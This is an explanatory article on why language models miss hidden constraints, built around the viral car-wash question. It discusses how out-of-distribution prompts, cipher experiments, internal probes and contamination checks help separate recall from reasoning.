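# Out-of-distribution prompts as a test of why language models miss constraints

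## Constraint failures and the question the test asks

An out-of-distribution prompt asks a language model about a setting that was uncommon in its training text. Researchers have used such prompts to study why models give advice that sounds sensible but cannot work, such as telling someone to walk to a car wash when the car has to be there. The model may be repeating a familiar answer, or it may be unable to work out what the situation requires. No familiar answer fits an unfamiliar setting, so these prompts should distinguish the two explanations.

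### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it picks one of the probable pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

Developers make such a program by training it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the program predicts the next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. After a huge number of adjustments, the model continues a new text much as similar texts in the training data continued. A question about a short trip resembles much published advice about exercise and fuel, which presumably favours walking. Further training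 turns the model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and follows instructions.

Researchers disagree about how far this method produces general skill. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a model's performance comes from reasoning that carries over to new tasks, and how much from recognising tasks that were frequent in training.

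Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) recounts two results from 2022. A few worked examples in the prompt raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. The sentence "Let's think step by step" raised another model's accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent without any examples.

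Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such models as generating several candidate results and comparing them before settling on one. The model produces the working as text, piece by piece, and the final answer continues from it. Zhang notes that researchers still disagree about whether the written steps amount to reasoning or to templates retrieved from the training data.

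### Stated and hidden constraints

A constraint is a condition that an answer must meet, and an answer that breaks one is a constraint failure. Some constraints are stated in the prompt, as when someone asks for a dinner recipe and adds that a guest is allergic to nuts. Others are hidden, so the reader has to infer them. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a cheap copy shop that cannot certify documents. Someone who needs a certified copy might ask whether to use that shop without mentioning who has the authority to certify, but advice to go there would still be useless.

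*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects hidden constraints with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A system reasoning about an action has no principled way to tell which of the many unstated facts are relevant. The problem is worst when the prompt also contains a cue, a prominent detail that suggests an answer by itself. The copy shop's low price is a cue because it suggests choosing the shop whether or not the shop can do the job.

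### The car-wash question

The best-known constraint failure comes from a post of 15 February 2026 on the social network Mastodon. Its author, who posts as Kévin, wanted to wash a car, wrote that "The car wash is 50 meters away", and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" According to Jo, he tried the question on four assistants, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said "walk". The short distance is the cue to walk, but the right answer is to drive, because of the hidden constraint that the car must be at the car wash. The post soon drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

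Four answers from four assistants are too few to generalize from. Within days, Opper AI, a company that runs a gateway to many developers' models, ran a larger trial. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes the procedure. Opper sent each model the original question ten times, with no other instructions, and required it to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Li and colleagues report that only five of the 53 models answered correctly across the repeated trials.

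That standard is strict, since a model that answered "drive" nine times out of ten would count among the 48 that fell short. Li and colleagues keep an all-correct criterion out of their main scores because it mixes the quality of a model's reasoning with chance variation between its answers. The count shows that reliable success was rare in February 2026, though some of the 48 models may have answered correctly some of the time.

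IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes one camp that took the answers as proof that the systems are not intelligent, and another that blamed the people asking for leaving out necessary information. Opper's trial included a check on the second complaint. Wunderlich reports that the polling firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". So most people can answer the question as it stands, though more than a quarter got it wrong. The figure is a poor benchmark for any single model, because it is the share of people who were right on one try each, whereas a model's score is the share of its ten tries that were right.

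The question has since lost much of its value as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says, without offering measurements, that it no longer works for people who try it at home because it has spread across Reddit and the models have learned it. Li and colleagues say more cautiously that exposure to the viral question may inflate current models' scores on questions of this type. A model trained after February 2026 could answer "drive" because its training text contains many people explaining that this is the answer. Its correct answer would therefore be as hard to interpret as the earlier wrong ones.

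### Why ignorance is not the explanation

The failure fits a wider pattern. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, summarising a February 2026 international scientific review, notes that general-purpose systems can excel in complex settings and still fail at simple tasks, such as counting objects or reasoning about physical space. In the car-wash case, the evidence suggests that the models do know a car has to be present for someone to wash it.

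Jo put a version of the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking every time. Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. Jo concedes that this question is leading, and a neutral "Are you sure?" would have tested self-correction better. Even so, the model could correct itself only if it was able to produce the missing fact, that the car needed to be at the car wash. In about a tenth of the failures across Jo's whole experiment, the response acknowledged this fact without a follow-up question and still recommended walking. One of these responses told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

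A broader study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), also supports this. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, added numbers that could prompt a calculation, and gave them to 12 models. They then took responses from four of the models that mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway, and asked those models about the same situations in other ways. When the researchers removed the task and asked only about the underlying fact, each of the four models correctly explained the impossibility in more than 90 per cent of cases.

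This result applies only to cases in which the original response already showed some awareness of the problem, because the researchers repeated the question only for those. Depending on the model, between 29 and 60 per cent of all responses carried out the task without raising the problem, and the result does not cover these. For the car wash, Jo's follow-up fills part of the gap, since most of the answers it corrected had shown no awareness of the constraint.

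So the models can usually state the condition, but their advice breaks it. One possible explanation is that the prompt resembles many earlier questions about short distances, and the model repeats the answer that usually followed them. Another is that the model can state the fact about cars when asked but cannot reliably work out what a goal requires.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, leans towards a version of the first. He points out that language models predict the next piece of text and can go wrong on a kind of question they have not seen before. He adds that the failures come mostly from smaller models or from models with their "thinking" mode switched off. Extended reasoning probably helps, but it does not eliminate the failures. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered only 57.8 per cent of prompts correctly when some object had to be at the destination.

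Asking more questions of the ordinary kind will not settle the matter, because a right answer is ambiguous too. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken the car's location into account or, as Li and colleagues observe, because it treats driving as the safe reply to any walk-or-drive question. The same ambiguity affects older demonstrations. In 2020 a user of the forum LessWrong posted a conversation in which GPT-3, an early large language model, answered simple questions about physics. In the discussion, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, one commenter objected that the model had partly memorised a body of web text that probably included many basic physics questions with their answers.

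### The proposed test

The proposed test still requires workable advice, but in a world that works differently. A prompt might say that gravity pulls everything away from the ground, then ask for help with an ordinary task, such as crossing an open yard. Nearly all people who write about yards assume that people stay on the ground. In this world, a person who steps outside without holding on to anything falls into the sky, so advice to walk across breaks a constraint. The prompt states the change in gravity but not the constraint, which the model has to infer. Since few texts discuss errands in such a world, a stock answer is likely to be wrong.

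People hope that good advice about the inverted world will show that the model worked out the condition, and that advice suited to the ordinary world will show that it was reciting. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues state this reasoning carefully. If a model has a general procedure for a task, it should do about as well when the usual conditions change, provided the changed task is no harder. If its procedure depends on the usual conditions, its performance should drop. A model may also combine both kinds of procedure, in which case the drop indicates that its ability depends partly on habits that do not transfer.

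Later work applies the idea to games and physics. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the rules in the prompt or relies on what it learned about the real world. It describes penalty shoot-outs in which, for example, a miss scores the point. Working out the winner takes only counting, so a wrong answer is hard to blame on difficult arithmetic. Zhang invents physical laws for a similar reason. The training data includes textbooks full of standard results, so a correct answer about real physics cannot separate reasoning from recall. When a model falls back on real physics in an invented world, the particular error it makes shows that it did so.

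*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest version of the inference. According to the paper, an AI model largely drafted it. One of its prompts doubles the strength of gravity and asks whether an iron ball or a feather lands first in a vacuum. The paper treats success on such prompts as reasoning from first principles, and a return to real-world physics as a sign that a model's understanding is "more associative than deductive". This prompt can't distinguish the two, because the ball and the feather land together in a vacuum however strong gravity is, so a model that recites the textbook answer passes. Inverting gravity is a better test because the ordinary answer is then wrong.

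## Three explanations of a constraint failure and what each predicts

A model could recommend walking to the car wash because the question is worded like earlier ones, because it applies a general rule about short trips, or because it doesn't work out that the car has to go too. These explanations predict different answers when the question changes.

### Memorised phrasing, shortcuts and failed inference

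The memorised-phrasing explanation is that wording common in the training text triggers the answer. A prompt in nearly the same words as many walk-or-drive questions in that text gets the reply that usually followed them, regardless of what the person wants to do on arrival.

A shortcut is a rule, such as "walk if the trip is short", that applies across many wordings but ignores the constraint. A model with this rule would recommend walking whether the user wrote "50 meters away" or "just across the street".

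Failed constraint inference means the model does not work out from the goal and the facts what condition the answer must meet. For the car wash, the goal is a clean car and the equipment can only clean a car that is there, so the car has to make the trip. A model could miss one of these steps, or it could complete them all and then leave the result out of its recommendation, as Jo's model seems to have done when it acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

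A model may answer by using a shortcut, a possibility people often leave out when they ask whether it memorised the answer or reasoned its way to it. A shortcut applies to sentences nobody has written before, so it isn't stored text, and it doesn't use the goal, so it isn't constraint inference.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in mathematics in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained a small neural network, of a kind that can only draw connected straight segments, on samples of the curve x² between −1 and 4. Its error never exceeded 0.27 within that range, but beyond it such a network continues its last segment in a straight line while the curve bends away. "Walk if the trip is short" is a similar approximation. It works for most errands but fails for a trip to the car wash.

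Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This condition is too strict for interpreting test results, because a model can get the right answer using the wrong rule. For example, a model that always answers "drive" gets the car wash question right.

The explanations can also combine. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes weak "inhibitory control", in which models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has shifted. Such a model might be able to infer the constraint but give the habitual answer unless something prompts it to make the inference. Jo's main experiment fits this description. The model always chose walking on the bare question, but recommended driving in 85 per cent of trials when the instructions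 made it set out the situation, task, action and result first. Assigning the model a role had no effect. The failure on the bare question was therefore not due to inability alone. But driving was the right answer in every trial, so instructions that merely made the model favour driving would have scored just as well.

### Grades of memorisation

"Memorisation" has several meanings. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) list three in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*: word-for-word reproduction of training text, a change in the model's answer when developers leave a particular example out of training, and poor performance on altered versions of familiar questions. They adopt the third. Under that definition, any shortcut that fails on an altered question counts as memorisation, whether the model stored a phrase or learned a general rule.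 Grading memorisation by how much the model has stored is clearer.

In the strongest form of memorization, the model has stored a text verbatim. Researchers test for this by giving it the start of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Verbatim recall probably didn't cause the first car-wash failures, because few texts could have contained that question with the wrong answer before it went viral.

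A weaker form of memorisation is a template with slots. The model has stored a pattern such as "The (place) is (distance) away, should I walk or drive?", along with the usual reply, and it accepts new places and distances, so changing those details does not reveal the memorisation. Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, a test that takes 100 templates from a set of school mathematics problems and makes 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. A model that memorised the method for each template could pass the new versions, though one that memorised only the original answers should fail.

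The weakest form is a bias toward frequent answers. The model hasn't stored any particular question, but when it is uncertain it leans toward text that was common in training. This is similar to a shortcut, except that a bias toward "walk" would operate at any distance, whereas the shortcut would produce "drive" for long trips. Li and colleagues found in *The Model Says Walk* that models moved toward driving as the distance grew, whether or not the constraint applied, which fits the shortcut better.

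### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to a constraint failure when the question changes. A similar case is having new tyres fitted at a shop 80 metres away, which also requires the car to be there.

| Explanation | The same question, reworded | A similar case | A changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrasing | The failure fades as the wording moves away from the familiar version. | The failure returns only if the new case shares the familiar wording. | The stock answer returns if the familiar wording is still there. Otherwise the explanation predicts no particular answer. |
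| Shortcut | The failure stays. | The failure appears wherever the same cue appears, and fades as the cue weakens. | The model applies its ordinary-world rule, and fails where that rule conflicts with the new conditions. |
| Failed constraint inference | The failure stays, unless the new wording makes the condition easier to infer. | The failure appears wherever the answer depends on a similar inference, even without a misleading cue. | The failure stays and may become more common, because there is more to work out. The errors need not resemble ordinary-world advice. |

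Rewording the prompt distinguishes memorised phrasing from the other two explanations fairly well. Distinguishing a shortcut from failed inference requires changing the cue that triggers the shortcut. For example, if the user asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash without mentioning the distance, a rule about short trips can't be applied, but a model that cannot infer that the car has to be there still has no sound basis for its answer.

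The type of error also helps distinguish the explanations. When gravity is inverted, a habit from the ordinary world would produce advice to stroll across the yard. A model that advises crossing in heavy boots has accounted for the danger of falling upwards but got the physics wrong, because gravity would pull the boots up as well.

### Reading the test in two directions

The test can start with a question the model answers well. If its advice turns bad when gravity is inverted, that suggests the original answer was recalled, provided that the new question is no harder and the model understood the change. Either condition can fail. Even someone who reasons well may make mistakes in an inverted world, because familiar expectations are wrong at every step. A comprehension check that asks an easier question about the change can show whether the model understood it, but not whether the two tasks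 are equally hard.

Suppose a model gets the car-wash question wrong but gives good advice in a world with inverted gravity. This suggests that the model can infer constraints and that something familiar in the car-wash question interfered. For this conclusion to hold, the constraint must be at least as hard to notice in the new prompt as in the car-wash question. This is doubtful, because mentioning inverted gravity signals that physical consequences matter, and the car-wash question contains no such signal. The good advice must also come from inferring the constraint, not from a habit of recommending caution in any strange situation.

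Even if these assumptions hold, a failure that disappears doesn't show which familiar feature caused it. Memorised phrasing and a shortcut both remain possible until someone rewords the original question. A failure that persists in both worlds is consistent with a shortcut or failed inference.

### Recall in simple ciphers

The best-known experiments on recalled success are older than the car-wash question. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported them in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. "Autoregression" is the technical term for next-word prediction. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), covers 11 tasks and adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

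One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding means counting back the same number of places, and the procedure is the same whether or not the message is a sensible sentence. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

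McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The model in effect looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and that probability is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate except the right one, and the second would not matter. When decoding is imperfect, several candidates remain plausible, and the model tends to choose the most common one.

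The errors support this account. When decoding a sentence about names that people "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 wrote the more likely word, "changed". It also turned a sentence about a university professor into a speech from *Hamlet* when the letters were shifted by ten places, which is an unusual shift.

The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, because forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and below 3 per cent on every other shift. It failed on the unfamiliar shifts even though the assumption of equal difficulty is nearly true here. A shift of 13 is slightly easier because the alphabet has 26 letters, so counting 13 places in the wrong direction still gives the right letter. But GPT-4 also handled shifts of 1 and 3, which lack that advantage.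 Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, though its accuracy also peaked at 13.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable tasks and answers are harder for models, not that models cannot handle them. Most of their prompts asked only for the answer, whereas Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had models write out the decoding step by step. According to The Decoder, accuracy depended on the probability of the answer, what the model had absorbed in training and the number of steps involved. So the models seem to have combined recall with real but error-prone decoding.

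*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on common and rare versions of five tasks. The model did about equally well on both, but differences appeared when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word began with the same letter, it sorted words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. The probability of the answer affected accuracy more than how common the task was. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The model also wrote more working when the answer was improbable.

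These percentages come from older models and are a poor guide to how well current models decode ciphers. But they show that a model can largely stop depending on familiar tasks and still be biased toward familiar answers. Similarly, a reasoning model might be able to infer constraints and still lean toward "walk".

### Signs of recall and computation inside models

Researchers have also looked for recall and computation inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can read or alter these states, and they can also edit the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

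Hong and colleagues ran four small models on two sets of questions, one that mostly requires reasoning and one that mostly requires recalling facts. They averaged the hidden states for each set and took the difference between the averages, which defines a direction. Questions that GPT-4o rated as requiring more reasoning tended to have hidden states further along this direction. The rank correlation was 0.84 in one model and 0.75 in another.

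When Hong and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the direction while the models answered, one model's score on a set of reasoning questions rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent. That was the largest effect, but in seven of the 12 comparisons on reasoning questions the gain was below two points. Weakening the direction hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original mathematics problems. The researchers suspect the models had seen the originals in training and partly remembered them.

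A less convincing check used 184 questions whose hidden states fell on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Adjusting the states raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent, but Hong and colleagues had selected only questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much such a direction shows, using 400 questions and one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction separated reasoning questions from factual ones with 99.75 per cent accuracy. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96 per cent, so much of the separation could reflect the different vocabularies of mathematics problems and trivia. The direction also differed substantially in a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, although the two groups remained just as easy to separate. Nabi does not claim that the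 direction causes the model to reason or recall. It is also hard to apply to the car-wash question, because it comes from sorting questions by type, and a model can give a recalled answer to a question that requires reasoning.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights. Changing some parts of the weights slightly makes a model's predictions much worse across a large sample of text, which indicates that many texts depend on those parts. Other parts matter to only a few texts. The researchers removed such parts from three layers of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights. The model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly before the edit and 3.4 per cent afterwards.

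The edited model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original scores on logical reasoning, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a source text, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised arithmetic or whether exact calculation relies on narrow parts of the weights. Either way, recall and reasoning are not cleanly separate. A rule about short trips would be useful across many texts, so this edit would presumably leave it in place, and the test would misclassify a shortcut as general reasoning.

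There is also evidence that models compute answers from stated facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the parts of the prompt that state the facts keep affecting the result after the model first processes them. The model looks the facts up again in its middle layers, and also in its late layers when a problem needs two linked steps. A model that responded only to the general form of the question would not need these lookups. But these logic problems state their facts, whereas a hidden constraint depends on a fact that the prompt leaves out.

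Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) provide the most direct evidence on hidden constraints in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They compared everyday scenarios in which a hidden constraint applied with versions without it, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's hidden state which version the model was reading. On scenarios that the probe had not seen in training, it was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

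A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also used activation patching, which copies the hidden state from a prompt that states the constraint into one that leaves it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer over the shortcut answer about 590-fold. It had little effect when the constraint did not apply, so it was not just pushing the model toward the cautious answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect whether or not the constraint applied.

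Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the constraint but fail to use it. If so, the failure comes at the last stage of constraint inference, after the model has worked out the condition. Their evidence is limited. They patched only one layer in each of two models, and a wider patch might have changed GPT-OSS-20B's answers too. Their scenarios also came from a benchmark whose pairs were often poorly matched. Li and colleagues later audited 100 of the pairs and found only four in which the two versions differed by a minimal edit. On average, the versions differed in length by about ten words. If the probe's training pairs were also poorly matched, the probe may have learned to detect differences in wording instead of the presence of a constraint.

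### Why behaviour does not settle the process

The patching result shows that two models can score alike and still respond to the same internal change in completely different ways. When the constraint applied, Qwen3-14B chose correctly 76.2 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 76.5 per cent, so a test made only of such questions would make them look equivalent. Their scores separated only when the constraint was absent, at 76.5 and 86.8 per cent respectively.

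The problem is general, because many procedures can give the same answers to any finite set of prompts, including a table of stored answers, a lucky shortcut and a correct inference. More varied prompts rule out some of them, and enough variety makes a table of stored answers implausible, but several procedures will always remain. Song and colleagues note that researchers usually assess reasoning from outputs, so Li and colleagues limit the claims of *The Model Says Walk* to behaviour. When they call an answer right for the wrong reason, they mean only that the model gives the same answer after the constraint is removed.

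Examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites recent findings that several distinct circuits (groups of connected components within a model) can produce equivalent behaviour. If a researcher finds a circuit that infers the car's location, the model may still have other ways to reach "drive".

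## What out of distribution means for a model trained on the web

In statistics, test inputs are out of distribution when they come from a different probability distribution than the training inputs. For example, a program that learned to read X-rays at one hospital gets out-of-distribution images at another hospital with different machines. For a single prompt, the term means more loosely that such a prompt would have been very unlikely in the training text.

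The boundary of a training distribution is sometimes obvious. Rocha and colleagues trained a network on one stretch of a curve, so any input beyond the endpoints is outside the distribution. A language model's training text has no such endpoints.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let x be an input and y the correct answer to it. The probability of meeting both together is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

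The first factor describes how often each input occurs, and the second describes which answer is right for a given input. Statisticians call a change in only the first factor covariate shift. A model trained on many questions about walking to cafés and few about car washes faces this shift when it is given car-wash questions, because the mix of questions is new but the right answers are the same.

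When the second factor changes, the same input has a different right answer. This is called concept shift. If a city bans cars from its centre, people may still ask "Should I drive to the shop?", but the old answer is now wrong.

Inverted gravity can count as either kind, depending on what we treat as the input. If the input x is the whole prompt, it includes the statement about gravity. The right answer to that prompt has never changed, but people rarely write such prompts. If the input is only the question about crossing the yard, the right answer has changed, and a shortcut that ignores the premise gives the old answer.

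### Why neither change is easy to establish

To show that a prompt is improbable under the training distribution, a researcher needs to know that distribution. OLMo 2's developers publish its training text, which runs to 4.6 trillion words and pieces of words, but most developers publish nothing comparable. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test material reaches a model, notes that the overlap between test material and a closed model's training data is often "unknown".

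A model also has more than one training distribution. After the web text, developers train it on example conversations and automatically scored tasks, so a prompt that is rare on the web may be common in a later stage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data for Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2. One of the later training sets contained at least 49.5 per cent of a published set of logic puzzles word for word, even though the developers had filtered for such overlaps. The developers had also reported Olmo 3's scores on those puzzles, and have since fixed the error.

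A change in the correct mapping from prompts to answers is no easier to document. Explanations of the car-wash failure rest on the assumption that the training text mostly recommends walking for short trips. That is plausible, but confirming it would require counting examples across every stage of training and every way of phrasing the question.

### A scale of novelty

Almost any prompt longer than a sentence or two is a string of words nobody has written before, so new wording is weak evidence that a prompt is out of distribution. A more useful question is how much of the prompt is still familiar to the model.

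| Step | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | The car-wash question in other words | The situation, the cue and the right answer |
| Same structure, new objects | New tyres at a shop 80 metres away | The pattern of a short trip on which the car has to come along |
| Changed rule | A penalty shoot-out in which a miss scores | The ordinary world, apart from one rule |
| Changed world | Crossing a yard when gravity pulls upwards | The words and the goal, but few of the physical expectations |

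Li and colleagues wrote six phrasings of each of their main scenarios, which is an example of the first step. The steps are only roughly in order, because wording, objects and rules can vary separately. For example, a car-wash question in rhyming verse might be less probable as text than a plain question about inverted gravity.

A prompt can also be of a familiar type even if its exact wording is new. *Benchmark Contamination* has a category for test items that are new and held out of training, but whose structure is so common in the training text that the model can skip the intended reasoning. The forum post *Numberwang* describes a likely case from a pilot experiment around the start of 2025, in which 11 models had to discover hidden rules about lists of numbers. One rule halved even numbers and replaced an odd number n with 5n + 1. The rule was easier to discover than the experimenters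 expected, possibly because the web has many descriptions of the "hailstone" sequence, which uses 3n + 1 instead. For their next experiment, they planned to generate whole domains at random, with invented objects such as "zorples" that a model could "splorficate".

Inverted gravity is a rare premise, but writers have used it. In the Japanese animated film *Patema Inverted* (2013), gravity pulls the heroine towards the sky, and she has to hold on to someone or something to avoid falling into it. Plot summaries and reviews of the film therefore contain almost exactly the constraint in the yard prompt. Some physics exercises also reverse the sign of gravitational acceleration. A model could draw on both, but neither covers carrying shopping across a yard, so the model would have to apply the premise to a new errand.

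### How researchers check for exposure

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or material that gives away their answers, in a model's training data. The simplest check looks for matching words. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) used such a check on 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8 per cent of them. The rate reached 66.7 per cent in philosophy. The developers of the six models in that audit do not publish their full training text, so a match makes exposure likely but does not prove it.

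A missing match is harder to interpret, because the training data may contain the same question in different words. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a developer's report on two new models, describes test problems whose Chinese translations appeared in the candidate training data. Some translations also changed the question slightly, for example by asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. These versions shared almost no word sequences with the originals, but a model could still learn the answers from them. The developers removed the cases they found.

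Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common such "semantic duplicates" are. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would enable a model to solve the test item. For the car-wash question, a joke about a man who walks to the garage to have his brakes checked might be a duplicate. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data into numerical representations of meaning, found the passages closest to each test item, and had a language model judge the matches. Every problem in one set of basic programming exercises had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 per cent of problems in a set from programming contests. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 per cent of the duplicates from the contest set. These counts are probably too low, because the search covered all the later training data but only 1 per cent of the web text and other early material.

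When the training data is secret, researchers can test a model for memorisation by asking it to pick an original passage from among altered copies. A model that has memorised the passage should pick the original more often than chance. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) ran this test on two closed models, using 200 published descriptions of places and, as a control, 200 unpublished ones. Jev-1.14 picked the original 28.6 per cent of the time for published descriptions and 30.6 per cent for unpublished ones, against 25 per cent by chance, so its above-chance score does not indicate memorisation. GPT-6 Luna scored 26.1 and 26.0 per cent respectively. Any preference for the original probably came from the smoother style of unaltered text. The test only detects verbatim memory, so it would miss a translated or paraphrased copy.

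Another check is to compare dates, since a model cannot have trained on something written after its release. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) compared how well models repaired software bugs that programmers had fixed before and after each model came out. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the later bugs, whereas memorisation would have helped them on the earlier ones. But the later set may have contained fewer hard bugs, which could hide any benefit from having seen the earlier fixes in training.

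### A study of invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) combined an unusual task with a search of training text. The label "stochastic parrot" dates from 2021, and many people now use it for the idea that language models only recombine surface patterns of words. The researchers described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them, without showing an example of a correct answer. Correct answers had to look unlike ordinary text, so habits learned from ordinary text would lead the models to wrong answers. GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 attempted each task 50 times, and Qwen3 did so with and without extended reasoning.

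One task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, while a control prompt listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs typically made up 56.6 per cent of all letter pairs under the first prompt and 0.2 per cent under the control. The pairs' presence in the prompt alone therefore can't explain their use. Llama 3, tested as a base model without assistant training, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

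Another task required a second, irrelevant verb in every clause. When the instructions added that this verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, all the models used less closely related verbs.

Translation was the hardest task. One version had about 15 rules and used strings of letters. Another had about 17 rules and required an answer made almost entirely of digits and punctuation, with 0 as the space between words, 8 for "cat" and 9 for "to be". On a similarity scale where 1 is a match with the answer key, the median score on the digit version was 0.65 for Qwen3 with extended reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Some translations by Qwen3 with reasoning matched an answer key exactly.

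To check whether the tasks appeared in training data, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 17 strings from the tasks and two general phrases for comparison. Sixteen of the 17 task strings appeared in none of the corpora. The other, a paraphrase of the rule that 0 marks a space, had between one and four matches in most of them. The matches they inspected came from an embroidery software manual and a forum question about email links, where "0x20" and "%20" are computer codes for a space. They also checked whether the text that usually followed parts of the prompts in these corpora would give the answers. In 11 of 12 trials, the most likely continuation was not even a fragment of the correct answer.

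The search makes it very unlikely that a model copied a whole answer from these corpora, but it is weaker evidence about the models with the most impressive results. The corpora include OLMo 2's training text, but the full training text of GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 3 is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Qwen3, which did best on the digit translation, saw in training. They can check this for OLMo 2, but it showed no detectable success on that task. The best-supported result is OLMo 2's performance on the story task, where the rare pairs made up 70.7 per cent of letter pairs under the new-language prompt and 0.6 per cent under the control.

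The search also looked for specific wording, so it could have missed paraphrases of a rule. Invented languages as a general type are not new, since "conlang" or "constructed language" occurs 420,915 times in OLMo 2's corpus, and a model may have learned from such text how to apply a made-up grammar. That would still be a general skill, which fits poorly with the idea that models only repeat surface patterns. But the prompts state their rules outright, so success on them does not show that models would infer a hidden constraint.

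### How a published question becomes training data

Once a test question is online, web crawlers copy it and the posts that discuss its answer. Developers may also unintentionally turn it into practice material. The Nemotron report found task descriptions from a test of command-line skills among candidate training tasks, nearly word for word but with different file paths. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, appeared as copies and paraphrases, and sometimes as steps in longer problems.

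Once a model has been tested on a question, the question may no longer be new to it. While developing their tasks, Zimmerman and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after they had typed it in. They think it very unlikely that this affected their results but cannot rule it out.

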